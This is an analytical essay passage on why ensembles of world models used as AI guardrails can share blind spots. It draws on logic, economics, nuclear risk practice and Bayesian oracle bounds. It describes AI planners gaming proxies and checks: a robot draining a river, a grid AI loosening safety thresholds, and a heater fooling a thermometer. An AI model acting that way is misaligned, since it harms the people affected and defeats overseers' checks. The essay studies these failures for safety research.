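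How much a set of hypotheses helps depends on where the hypotheses differ. Two models can share a vocabulary and still differ on which listed actions affect which listed facts. One might include burnt dinners as the only threat to the air, and another might add closed vents. Worst-case planning over both is an improvement because the plan must also work in the model that includes the vents. Seshia's term for what differs here is dynamics, and a set can hold any amount of this kind of disagreement. With 100 actions and 200 facts, there are 20,000 pairs in which the action either can or cannot affect the fact. That makes 2²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns of influence, a number with more than 6,000 digits.

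A set containing a model for every one of these patterns would make no assumption about which listed action affects which listed fact. Yet each model would still compute the next state of the 200 facts from only those facts and the chosen action. A 201st fact could not appear on the right-hand side of any axiom, so no model could represent the influence of a hidden cause. It could not appear on the left-hand side either, so a hidden harm would go unpredicted. Even models that disagreed about everything else would share the assumption that the listed facts form a closed system, because they use the same vocabulary.

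Reiter made the general point in Sandewall's panel that the language in which one writes one's theories determines one's ontology. If he is right, a team that agrees on a common language before its members write their separate models has already made its most far-reaching assumption together. Unlike the claim about burnt dinners, this assumption does not appear in any axiom.

The assumption is safest where something enforces it. Using separation logic, programmers can prove that code that sorts one list leaves another list unchanged, without describing the second list. This works because a proof about the code must also show that it touches only the memory locations specified for it. A faulty chip in which one location disturbs its neighbour could still invalidate the guarantee, but the programmer does not have to guess what else the code might affect.

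According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of classical AI similarly observed that its successes came in chess and other small domains where people knew all the potentially relevant facts in advance. This is a reason to start with software, as ARIA's programme now plans to do. A river, a house or a hospital isn't bounded in this way, so designers who model one have to rely on their own judgement of what can affect what.

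### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

A logician might object that closure need not be so rigid. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. Since the 1980s, researchers have developed non-monotonic logics, which allow a system to withdraw a conclusion when new information arrives. If a closure assumption is only a default, the system can drop it as soon as it proves wrong.

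McCarthy's *circumscription* is the best-known logic of this kind to come out of the qualification problem. To circumscribe a property P is to assume that the only things with P are those that must have it, given the facts. Let T(P) stand for the known facts about P, and T(Q) for the same facts with another property Q written in place of P. Circumscription adds the following rule for every property Q that the language can express:

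If T(Q) holds, and everything with Q also has P, then everything with P also has Q.

Suppose the facts are that 1, 2 and 3 are blocks. Let P be "is a block" and Q be "is 1, 2 or 3". Q fits the facts, and everything that satisfies Q is a block, so the rule implies that every block is 1, 2 or 3. If someone then adds that 4 is a block, Q no longer fits the facts and the conclusion no longer follows.

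McCarthy explains the purpose of circumscription with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A listener suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge, which the puzzle doesn't mention but doesn't rule out. When told he can't use a bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and when told the official solution, he objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. There is no end to such suggestions, so they can't all be excluded one by one. Circumscription excludes them together by assuming that nothing prevents the use of the boat unless the facts imply that something does.

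To make this work, McCarthy had to add a new kind of object to the language, the unspecified "something" that may be wrong with a boat. A person can then record that something besides the leak is wrong with the boat, without knowing what. A model of the old house could likewise contain the rule that closing the vents is safe unless something makes it unsafe.

But if the facts don't imply that anything makes closing the vents unsafe, circumscription concludes that nothing does. Ten models with the same rule and the same facts would all reach this conclusion. The opposite default, that something may always be wrong, would block every plan. McCarthy called such conclusions conjectures that the stated facts include all the relevant ones. He wrote that circumscription seems to be a rule of inference in a puzzle, but is a rule of conjecture in life. If six people really faced this problem at a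 river, a sensible adviser would treat the absence of a bridge as a hypothesis and perhaps check for one.

The logic also does not produce the information that would overturn the conjecture. The property Q in the rule can be anything that the existing language can express, but no step of the method adds a word to that language. Once somebody writes that a gas fire with closed vents gives off carbon monoxide, and that carbon monoxide makes the air unsafe, the system withdraws its conclusion, and the rest of the model does not need to be rewritten. This is convenient for whoever maintains the model, but that person, or some method for learning new variables from experience, still has to supply the word "carbon monoxide" and the reason it matters.

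A planner must also correct its reasoning in time. McCarthy notes that a program could carry out a plan based on circumscription immediately, or could be more careful and first look for facts that might change it. If the planner withdrew its approval of the closed vents the next morning, its reasoning would then be right, but the gas would already have been deadly for several hours.

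## Does an omitted variable usually matter?

Most omissions are harmless. The water company's models leave out the colour of its pumps and the names of its customers, but this won't make anyone ill. A shared ontology is a practical problem only if some omitted variables are dangerous and a planner is likely to disturb them.

### What happens to things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot that can change them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but increasing any of them uses up some of a limited resource. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives the robot a *proxy*, a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot improves the world by that measure for as long as it can.

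Suppose a robot divides the 100 million litres a reservoir releases each day between a town's taps and the river below the dam. The residents care about both, with diminishing returns, so the value to them is √town + √river. The proxy includes only the town's water.

| Town (million litres) | River (million litres) | Value to residents |
|---|---|---|
| 36 (start) | 64 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
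| 64 | 36 | 14.0 |
| 81 | 19 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The first transfers help because the town starts out short of water. Beyond an even split, each extra litre for the town does the residents more harm than good, but the proxy keeps rising, so the robot keeps transferring water until the river is dry.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's changes eventually settle, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If the river still held any water, the robot could raise the proxy by moving another litre to the town, so its changes would not have settled yet.

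Ending at the floor isn't always a disaster. A law that kept at least 36 million litres in the river would stop the robot at the third row, where the residents are no worse off than at the start. The main theorem therefore has two conditions. First, for any chosen level of value, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or worse than that level. (In mathematical terms, the states that are both possible and at least that good form a compact set.) Second, an unmentioned attribute must have a low enough floor. If both hold, the robot ends below the chosen level, whichever attributes the proxy mentions and whatever optimisation method the robot uses. Loss can be unlimited only if something can keep getting worse. In the reservoir example, value stops falling at 10, when the river is empty.

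The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, good engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but can include only two of these in the proxy. Whichever two they choose, optimising the proxy eventually leaves them worse off than they were at the start.

The theorem covers fewer omissions than its conclusion suggests. It applies only to attributes the person values, which excludes the colour of the pumps, and those attributes must compete, so that improving one worsens another. Closing the vents in the old house meets both conditions because it saved energy at the expense of clean air. The water company gains nothing from the arsenic in the wells, so the theorem doesn't cover that omission. The well plan still makes people ill, but this is bad luck that the theorem gives no reason to expect.

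A goal that omits something also differs from a world model that omits it. If the models forecast their own variables correctly, a plan that maximises the town's supply in the models also maximises it in reality, and the theorem applies to the hidden harm. If the models omit a cause of those variables, their forecasts are wrong, so the planner may miss its stated goal and the theorem does not directly apply. It also does not apply to a planner that stops at the first acceptable plan. If the planner instead optimises for something else among the acceptable plans, such as low cost, that puts pressure on the omitted variables.

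The computer scientist Stuart Russell had made a similar point more informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), writing that a system whose objective depends on only some variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". The qualifier "often" is needed because optimising an objective gives no reason to change a variable that doesn't affect that objective.

Two forum posts dispute how often this happens. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* says Russell is probably right when optimisation drives the mentioned variables to values that would not occur naturally, but that the claim is less obvious when they need only take plausible values. *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme values are likely only if the optimiser knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. This is a fair point about uncertainty that the planner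 can represent, but a worst-case planner hedges only against possibilities in its models. The heating controller's caution about insulation made closing the vents look better, because the saving was largest in the draughty house.

### Leaving out people

Designers also omit variables that are hard to predict, and we have no reason to expect those omissions to be harmless. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that the human social world has been left out for this reason. People who discuss world models usually have physics in mind, such as how objects move and what happens when a robot pushes them. But a world model meant to veto every harmful output of an AI system would also have to forecast how people will react.

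One of his examples is a chatbot whose user comes to believe that the chatbot has thoughts and feelings. To judge whether a reply is safe, the model would need to predict what this user will believe after reading it, often from very little evidence about the user. The water company similarly needs to predict how many households will react to what it says. If it announces a possible shortage, they may fill their baths and cause one. Their reaction is a hidden cause in any model that treats demand as a function of the weather alone.

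Worden also explains why designers prefer physics. A physical theory has fairly precise limits (Newton's laws work at speeds far below that of light), explains a lot of data from a few assumptions, and usually makes predictions. Theories of society tend to have vague limits, and researchers seldom compare them systematically with large amounts of data. A good theory of society might even imply that people are unpredictable.

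This persuasively explains why a set of models would all omit the same things, since every team finds the same things hard. It is weaker evidence that current proposals omit them. Worden himself thinks that Yoshua Bengio, who has proposed a world model as a guardrail for other AI systems, probably means to include the social world. He suggests representing it with broad probability distributions, which would make the guardrail more conservative. But a guardrail that treats nearly any human reaction as possible may have to reject nearly any plan that affects people.

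### Weak links between parts

The best general reason to think omissions are harmless is that most things have little effect on most other things. The economist Herbert Simon made this idea precise in *The architecture of complexity* (1962), where he calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the links within its parts are strong and the links between them are weak but not zero.

He describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperatures will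 change.

Simon concludes that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that in the long run it depends on them only through aggregates, such as a neighbouring room's average temperature. A model of one room can therefore leave out the individual cubicles next door at any time scale, and over short periods it can leave out the whole neighbouring room.

How long a model of one room can safely omit the room next door depends on how quickly heat passes through the wall between them. Suppose two rooms of equal size start at 30°C and 10°C, and the temperature difference shrinks by 1 per cent an hour. A model of the warm room that omits the cold one predicts a constant 30°C. It is wrong by 0.1 degrees after an hour, which hardly matters, but by nearly 10 degrees after two weeks.

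Simon argues that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature, though he acknowledges that they make up very few of the systems one could imagine. Electrical forces, for example, are much stronger than gravity but matter less in astronomy because positive and negative charges largely cancel within ordinary matter. He finds the same structure in companies, where most people deal mainly with their own department, and in economies, where the price of a commodity depends mostly on the prices of a few others. He makes an exception for household consumption, which has strong links to most of the economy. That exception supports Worden, since people connect parts that would otherwise be nearly separate.

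The philosopher Paul Cilliers, in an introduction to a reprint of Simon's essay, calls the assumption "a little optimistic". He argues that links cutting across the parts are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in general. According to a reader's notes on the essay, *The Architecture of Complexity by Simon, H. A. (1962)*, Simon himself raised the possibility that complex systems without this structure might largely escape our observation and understanding. If so, we would overestimate how common nearly decomposable systems are, because they are the ones we manage to study.

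Even where Simon is right, his argument justifies leaving out only the details of a distant part, or a weak link over a short period. It doesn't cover the gas fire, which is in the same room as the people who breathe its fumes.

### Summaries that keep what matters elsewhere

Research on *natural abstractions* develops a similar idea with probability theory. The hypothesis is that most low-level detail has no influence at a distance, so different minds studying the same world will tend to settle on the same few summaries. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when two models' summaries must match. A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations. They call it *natural* over two parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

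- **Mediation.** Once the latent variable is known, learning about one part gives no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either part is enough by itself to determine the latent variable.

Temperature is approximately natural over two well-separated portions of gas in equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either portion, and once we know the temperature, the exact positions of the molecules in one portion give no further information about the other. A model can therefore omit those positions and predict the distant gas just as well.

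Suppose Alice and Bob have different models that make the same predictions about both parts, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can calculate her variable from every such variable Bob might have if and only if hers is natural. A natural variable can be calculated this way because Bob's variable must contain all the information the two parts share, and redundancy ensures that Alice's contains only shared information.

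The result also holds approximately. In one example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side comes up more often in each. Because the two batches usually agree, the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in a batch, compared with 1 bit for a single fair toss.

Natural latents don't always exist. An exact one exists only if the two parts are independent given something that can be learned from either part alone. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts. It shows that one person can translate the other's summary, but not that either summary includes everything relevant to safety.

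Many dangers fail the redundancy condition for natural latents. Arsenic in a single well is not a natural latent over all the company's wells, because testing the other wells wouldn't reveal it. Mediation gives some reason to think the arsenic won't affect the water elsewhere, but people who drink from the contaminated well need a model that includes it.

Convergence on the same summaries would also help explain how models come to share an ontology. If independent teams all keep the temperature, they may all discard the same details. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) treats world models as transducers, machines that turn a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. It reports that most results find some convergence between models trained for similar tasks, but that the extent is unclear.

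### What changes when a planner searches

Suppose one plan in 100 does harm through an omitted variable. If the harm is unrelated to a plan's score, the winning plan is harmful about one time in 100. If the harm is what gives the plan the best score, as with the closed vents, a planner that compares all 100 plans will choose the harmful one every time. So dangerous omissions can be much more common among winning plans than among ordinary ones.

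A search can also make a summary stop working. The water in a well-mixed tank has a single temperature, so one thermometer near the top is enough. Then a planner finds that a small heater beside the thermometer produces the target reading with much less energy. The water at the bottom stays lukewarm, and legionella bacteria can multiply there. A single temperature was a good summary only while the top and bottom matched, and the planner's objective didn't require them to match.

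Past data may not show the designer that a variable is missing. According to *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025), learners that compress their data tend to keep features that remain stable as conditions change. Those features tend to match real causes if the training data include varied interventions and the causes are roughly separable, but otherwise they may not. A model trained only on mixed tanks has no data from such interventions.

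*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI system that must reduce the number of outages on an electricity grid. Most of these outages are protective shutdowns triggered by sensors, so the system loosens the safety thresholds. The number of outages falls, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The danger comes from the system's competence, since random changes to the software would probably have done little damage.

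They also prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's wishes a safe objective must contain. The bound is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, divided by the probability that a capable agent can bring about a given outcome. But the theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. They relax this assumption only by grouping similar outcomes, whereas real designers can generalise much more widely.

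The size of the bound also depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If the safety threshold is 0.5, the corresponding figure for an arbitrary objective is 0.01, and an agent can bring about a given outcome one time in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. That is 0.3 megabytes, which is not much of an obstacle. Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be prohibitive. They think a designer could manage the terabytes that describing one outcome might take, but might have to describe millions or billions of outcomes because any single one is so unlikely to be attainable.

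A planner that stays close to familiar plans has less opportunity to disturb omitted variables. Suppose it may take each course of action at most five times as often as human operators did. The probability of any outcome is the sum, over all courses of action, of how often each is taken times the probability that it leads to that outcome. Each term can grow at most fivefold, so the sum can grow at most fivefold. This holds even for an outcome that no model can describe, as long as the surroundings respond to each course of action as they did before.

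This works only if the actions are familiar. Familiar predictions are not enough, because the old house was at an ordinary temperature whether its vents were open or closed. But if its owners had closed the vents on one winter day in 1,000, the controller could have closed them on at most five in 1,000.

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result for a planner that is penalized for departing from baseline policies. However little information the designer supplies, some objective and penalty strength let the planner do better than the baseline, provided the baseline policies sometimes differ in value. The proof doesn't show which objective or penalty strength to use.

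Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise show that if the robot holds every unmentioned attribute fixed, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard to do when the attributes are many and unknown. Planning for the worst case is no substitute, because if the robot might do unlimited damage to an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, the plan with the best worst case is to switch it off at once.

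Keeping a planner close to past behaviour also prevents it from finding new treatments. If operators never tried a treatment, its past frequency is zero, so a limit of five times the past frequency rules it out. To allow new treatments, a designer has to relax the limit, which weakens the protection against variables that no model contains.

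## Can a set of models hold a probability for something it cannot describe?

If a designer suspects that every model leaves something out, the simplest way to put a number on that suspicion is to add a *catch-all hypothesis*, which states only that none of the listed models is right, and give it a probability of, say, 2 per cent. Some suspicion is reasonable, because scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, as the philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued. But it is hard to see what a planner could calculate from that probability.

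### A probability without a prediction

An ordinary world model gives a probability of harm for each plan, but the catch-all gives none, because "something else is true" implies nothing about the temperature of a house or the air in it. In the old house with the gas fire, the risk of breaking the specification under the model with average insulation was 0.4 per cent with the vents open and 0.2 per cent with them closed. Suppose this model has a probability of 98 per cent and the catch-all has the other 2 per cent. The total risk with closed vents is then 0.98 × 0.2 per cent, plus 2 per cent of an unknown number between 0 and 1. That gives a range of about 0.2 to 2.2 per cent with closed vents, and the same calculation gives about 0.4 to 2.4 per cent with open vents. The limit of 1 per cent falls within both ranges, so the planner can neither approve nor reject either plan.

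A worst-case planner must use the highest value, certain harm. Every plan, even switching off the heating, then has a worst case of 100 per cent, so the planner cannot rank them. A Bayesian planner could assume a lower risk under the catch-all, such as 10 per cent. Using the same figure for both plans adds 0.2 percentage points to each, and the planner still closes the vents. To change the ranking, the designer would have to treat some plans as more exposed to surprises than others, perhaps because people have more experience of living with open vents.

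Data do not help set the probability of the catch-all either. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, and the catch-all does not specify a probability for the data.

Economists have nevertheless included the unknown in their standard theory of choice. In a model by Karni and Vierø (2016), a decision maker assigns a probability to discovering unknown consequences, and a utility (a measure of how good or bad an outcome is) to consequences that nobody can yet describe. Economists infer these numbers from the person's choices. A water company that paid extra to keep using a familiar river might reveal how much it feared surprises from the wells, but not how much arsenic they contained.

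### Why one list of states leaves no room for unawareness

The catch-all is meant to represent unawareness inside a fixed list of possibilities. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) proves a theorem that shows how badly this can fail. One of its examples is a man who has a house built without foreseeing that city regulations will forbid his planned driveway. He doesn't know there is anything to ask the city, whereas someone who was merely unsure about the regulations would know he was unsure and could ask.

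Let S be the list of all states in a model, and let an event be any set of those states, such as the states in which the city forbids the driveway. For an event E, K(E) is the set of states in which the man knows that E holds, and U(E) is the set of states in which he is unaware of E. The theorem uses four conditions:

- **Plausibility.** If he is unaware of E, he doesn't know E, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know it.
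- **KU introspection.** He never knows that he is unaware of a specific event. He may suspect that he has overlooked something, but not that it is the driveway rule.
- **AU introspection.** If he is unaware of E, he is also unaware of being unaware of E.
- **Necessitation.** He knows whatever is true in every state.

Each condition looks harmless, but together they rule out unawareness altogether. Suppose there is a state in which the man is unaware of E.

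1. By AU introspection, he is also unaware of the event U(E), which is his own unawareness.
2. Plausibility applies to this event too, so he doesn't know that he doesn't know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, he doesn't know U(E) in any state. "He does not know U(E)" is therefore true in every state.
4. By necessitation, he knows whatever is true in every state, so he does know that he doesn't know U(E). This contradicts step 2.

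In symbols, with ¬ for "not", the proof is a single line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

Dekel and colleagues also try replacing necessitation with the condition that anyone who knows one event knows everything it implies, but this does not help much. Under that condition, a person who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing, which is implausible because someone who forgot about driveways can still know other things.

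They trace the problem to the fact that the states serve as both the analyst's description of how the world might be and the man's own. But if the man understands every state on the list, he has already thought of the driveway rule.

The theorem concerns knowledge, and a hypothesis set contains probabilities. But Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, points out that standard accounts of probabilistic and ambiguous belief also satisfy necessitation. Any probability distribution over the list gives the whole list a probability of 1, which leaves nothing for a state that is not on it. The same is true of every distribution in a set used to represent Knightian uncertainty, which Schipper calls ambiguity. He therefore treats unawareness, in which people can't list all the possibilities, as a third case beside risk and ambiguity.

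*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) disputes the theorem's conclusion, arguing that Dekel and colleagues do not establish that standard state spaces cannot represent unawareness. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and finds no reason why such spaces could not model two of them. Standard state spaces may therefore still be useful for describing people, but a planner would still have a problem, because the probabilities of its listed states already add up to 1, which leaves none for anything else. If the designer adds "something else" as another state, that state is just the catch-all again.

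### Several lists instead of one

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) avoids the theorem by using several state spaces, some with a richer vocabulary than others. Schipper's survey illustrates this with the sale of a firm whose shares are worth $100. The owner knows that a lawsuit might reduce their value by $20 but has never thought of a new use for the firm's product. The buyer has thought of the new use, which might add $20, but not of the lawsuit.

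The richest space has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit and new use. Another space covers only the lawsuit, another only the new use, and the poorest covers neither. Whichever of the four states is the true one, the owner considers only the states in the lawsuit space, where "the product has a new use" is neither true nor false. His unawareness causes no contradiction, because he no longer has to understand every state in the model.

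This still leaves out a person who realises that he might be missing something. According to Schipper, this case is dealt with by Halpern and Rêgo (2013), whose subject can know that there are events he is unaware of, though he can't say which. A sensible designer of world models is in roughly the same position.

These theories help describe somebody else's blind spot. An economist who has heard about both the lawsuit and the new use can draw all four spaces and predict how the owner and the buyer will behave. But if the firm's accountant is also stealing from it, and nobody has thought of that, none of the spaces includes the theft. Similarly, an auditor comparing the vocabularies of two design teams could find variables that only one team has, but not a variable that both lack.

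### When someone adds the missing state

Suppose somebody does think of the missing possibility. The planner then needs new probabilities, and ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't supply them, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities already on the list. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for this situation, which is to keep the old possibilities in the same proportions as before. If π₀ stands for the old probabilities and π₁ for the new ones, then for any two old events E and F,

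π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F).

Reverse Bayesianism gets its name because it resembles ordinary updating in reverse. When evidence eliminates a possibility, a Bayesian scales up the probabilities of the others by a common factor. A reverse Bayesian scales down the probabilities of the existing possibilities by a common factor when a new one appears.

Suppose a gauge at the water company shows that less water is flowing into the town. The engineers consider three explanations. Then one engineer suggests that the gauge might be broken, and they give this a probability of 20 per cent.

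| Explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The river is low | 60% | 48% |
| A main is leaking | 30% | 24% |
| A pump is faulty | 10% | 8% |
| The gauge is broken | not considered | 20% |

A low river is still six times as likely as a faulty pump. But the rule doesn't determine the 20 per cent. The engineers could have chosen 1 per cent or 90 per cent and kept the same proportions.

In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson ask whether the Bayesian principle of changing as few beliefs as possible extends to cases like this. In the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, Stefánsson writes that they think keeping the proportions is not the right response in general. They do not find the arguments for it compelling, but they defend a more restricted principle.

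The table shows how the rule can go wrong. Suppose the engineers had considered a pump fault unlikely because another gauge, of the same make, showed the pump running normally. Once they realise that these gauges can break, they have less reason to trust that reading. A pump fault should then become more likely relative to a low river, so the ratio of six to one should fall.

Defenders of the rule have allowed for such cases. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) accepts that becoming aware of something often provides information in itself, and it separates expanding awareness from the ordinary updating that may come with it. Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, also drop the requirement of fixed proportions, since telling people something can inform them and extend their awareness at the same time. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out states that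 previously seemed possible. Schipper (2025) shows that someone with even a slight doubt about her original probabilities may abandon them when she becomes aware of a new event. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, instead argues from counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani that we need an account of how the list of possibilities changes before we can decide how to extend probabilities to the new list.

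A planner could use any of these rules to correct its probabilities after someone has thought of the broken gauge, but none of them would have protected a plan it approved before then. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) comes closer to what a planner needs, because its agent has beliefs about meeting new kinds of object before it meets them. These beliefs are about how often surprises occur, which a designer might hope to measure.

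### Where an error rate could come from

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an allowance for model error of (1 − ε)ⁿ for *n* steps, which requires a number of this kind for ε, the probability of an error at each step. If ε is 0.0001, the guarantee is 99 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 10,000. A controller that makes one decision a minute takes about 10,000 steps in a week. A 99 per cent guarantee for that week would require an ε of about one in a million.

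The paper requires only that engineers have "reason to believe" in their value of ε. A good track record is one reason. If the model's errors are independent and it has made none in 30,000 steps, we can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is at most about one in 10,000. To be as confident that the rate is at most about one in a million, we would need three million steps without an error, which would take nearly six years at one step a minute. The conditions would also have to stay the same throughout, and a planner that searches for unusual plans changes them.

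Engineers could also use past observations to estimate the chance that the next one will be of a new kind, without having to describe that kind. A statistical rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If the water company had logged 2,000 interruptions to supply, and six causes appeared only once, the estimate would be 6 ÷ 2,000, or 0.3 per cent. But the log would never include arsenic, because arsenic doesn't interrupt the supply.

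Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current physical theories are completely accurate in certain domains, so error from the laws themselves would be negligible there. But they acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't supply.

Even a good estimate of ε may not fit the formula. A variable is either in the model or not, so an omission isn't a new risk at every step. Suppose engineers estimate a 1 per cent chance that an omission makes the model wrong from the start, and spread this over 10,000 steps as one in a million per step. The formula then gives a guarantee of 99.99 per cent for the first 100 steps, but the chance that the model is right for those steps is only 99 per cent.

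ε does not measure the risk of a hidden harm. With perfect heating models, ε would be zero and the guarantee 100 per cent, but the house would still fill with carbon monoxide.

### How nuclear regulators treat the same gap

Nuclear regulators have also had to decide what to do about incomplete models, and their method doesn't include an ε for the unknown.

Operators of American reactors use probabilistic risk assessments, which model how accidents could start and develop and estimate how often they would damage the core. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains how to handle gaps in what these assessments include. It distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers in an assessment, about which model to use, and *completeness uncertainty*,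 which comes from contributors to risk that the assessment leaves out.

Some of these omissions are known. A plant's risk assessment may leave out earthquakes, or accidents while the reactor is shut down. The operator can extend the model, or show that the missing risk is small even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Drouin and colleagues state that this second approach, called bounding analysis, works only for known omissions. For unknown ones, they refer to other methods, such as safety margins.

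If the assessment doesn't cover fires, the operator can also narrow a proposed change to the plant so that it doesn't affect any equipment that limits the risk from fire. The change then leaves that risk as it was, so nobody needs to know how large it is. An AI planner could likewise leave alone whatever its models don't cover, but only where its designers know what that is.

The guidance refers to a worked example of this process, in which the operator of an imaginary plant asks to keep a cooling system out of service for up to seven days at a time instead of three. The first calculation gives a risk that could exceed the regulator's guideline. The operator makes the fire analysis more realistic, adds precautions, and then tests how much the result depends on doubtful assumptions. Where the result is close to the guideline, the operator identifies further precautions. The calculated risk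 is one part of the decision, and the regulator can also ask for monitoring after the change.

Safety margins can protect against a hidden cause that acts through a variable engineers already monitor. For example, a vessel that can withstand twice the expected pressure will survive a moderate excess, whatever causes it. But engineers can't set a margin on a quantity nobody has thought to measure, so margins don't protect against a hidden harm such as the arsenic in the wells, which a larger reserve of water would not have removed.

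### What happens when every model is wrong

A planner that starts with an incomplete set of models can use data only to shift probability among those models. If one of them is true and has a positive prior probability, then under fairly general conditions its probability approaches 1 as independent data accumulate. In 1966, Robert Berk studied what happens when none of the models is true. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* states a version of the result, in which the probability settles on the models with the lowest *relative entropy* from the truth. Relative entropy is the average, over real data, of the logarithm of an observation's real probability divided by the probability the model gives it. The models that end up with the probability are the least wrong in the set by this measure, but they may still be very wrong.

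The factory's two relief valves each fail on 1 per cent of days, and the cold makes them fail together on 0.5 per cent of days. Suppose the set contains three models, which put each valve's daily failure rate at 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent, and all three treat the valves as independent. The engineers assign the models equal probabilities at the start and test both valves every day for 1,000 days. They see the expected 20 failures, ten of which occur on the five days when both valves fail.

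Bayes' rule now gives the 1 per cent model a probability of about 98 per cent. That model predicts that both valves fail on one day in 10,000. The worst case across the original three models was one day in 2,500. More testing has again made the forecast worse, even though the engineers now test both valves on the same days.

The data already included the five joint failures, but they make no difference to the comparison between the three models. The valves are independent in each model, so the probability of the data depends only on the total number of failures, not on whether they fall on the same days. Under the 1 per cent model, five or more joint failures in 1,000 days would have a probability of less than one in ten million. An engineer would take that as a sign that the model was wrong, but Bayes' rule only compares the models with each other, and the other two explain the joint failures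 no better.

### What the Bayesian oracle bounds assume

The safety bounds in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, by Bengio, Cohen, Malkin and others, depend on the true theory being in the set. The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. The committee rejects any action that even one member considers too dangerous.

The set must also be countable, meaning that one could number the theories 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the true theory must have a prior probability above zero. The paper proves that if the data are independent and come from a fixed source, a suitably cautious theory will, after enough observations, predict at least as much harm as the true one. It doesn't give the number of observations needed.

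Another result allows the data to change over time. Its estimate of the probability of harm is the highest that any theory on a shortlist predicts. A theory is on the shortlist if it has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the true theory stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − δ. For the three valve models, the prior probability of the truth is zero, so no positive α meets this condition.

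The paper tests the method in a simple game, in which a player repeatedly chooses between ten actions and the game "explodes" if a reward is too high. There are 1,024 theories about the rewards, all equally likely at the start, and the experimenters always draw the true theory from among them. To get a 95 per cent guarantee, α would have to be below about 0.00005. With a very small α, the method rejected almost every action, so the player rarely died but earned little. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50 per cent chance of causing an explosion. The experiment shows how caution reduces earnings, but it doesn't test what happens when the true theory is missing from the set.

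A designer could try to satisfy the assumption by making the set enormous. The set could include every theory that a computer program can express and still be countable. The true theory of the valves would only need to give the right probability of a joint failure, even if it didn't mention cold weather. But a huge set leaves very little prior probability for each theory. If a designer halves the prior for every extra bit of program length, a true theory of 100 bits starts with a probability of about one in 10³⁰. The simplest bound in the paper divides by this prior, so almost any surviving theory that predicts harm would push the bound above 1. The paper notes that this can happen and lists excessive caution as an open problem.

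The method has an advantage over a specification about water shortages, because every theory predicts "harm" directly. If the data included reports of illness, a theory fitted to them could predict harm from the well plan without containing a variable for arsenic. The paper leaves the construction of such data to future work. It also considers a rival theory that predicts when harm will be *recorded* and agrees with the true theory on everything else. No data can distinguish the two while the records are accurate, but if illnesses go unrecorded, the rival will fit the data better.

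Bengio and his colleagues hope eventually to drop the requirement that a single theory in the set be right about everything. They suggest looking for bounds based on partial explanations, like the accounts of what could go wrong that people consider before a risky decision. For example, "a gas fire in a sealed room can kill" would be enough reason to reject the closed vents, even without a full model of the house.

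## Have whole sets of models missed the same variable in practice?

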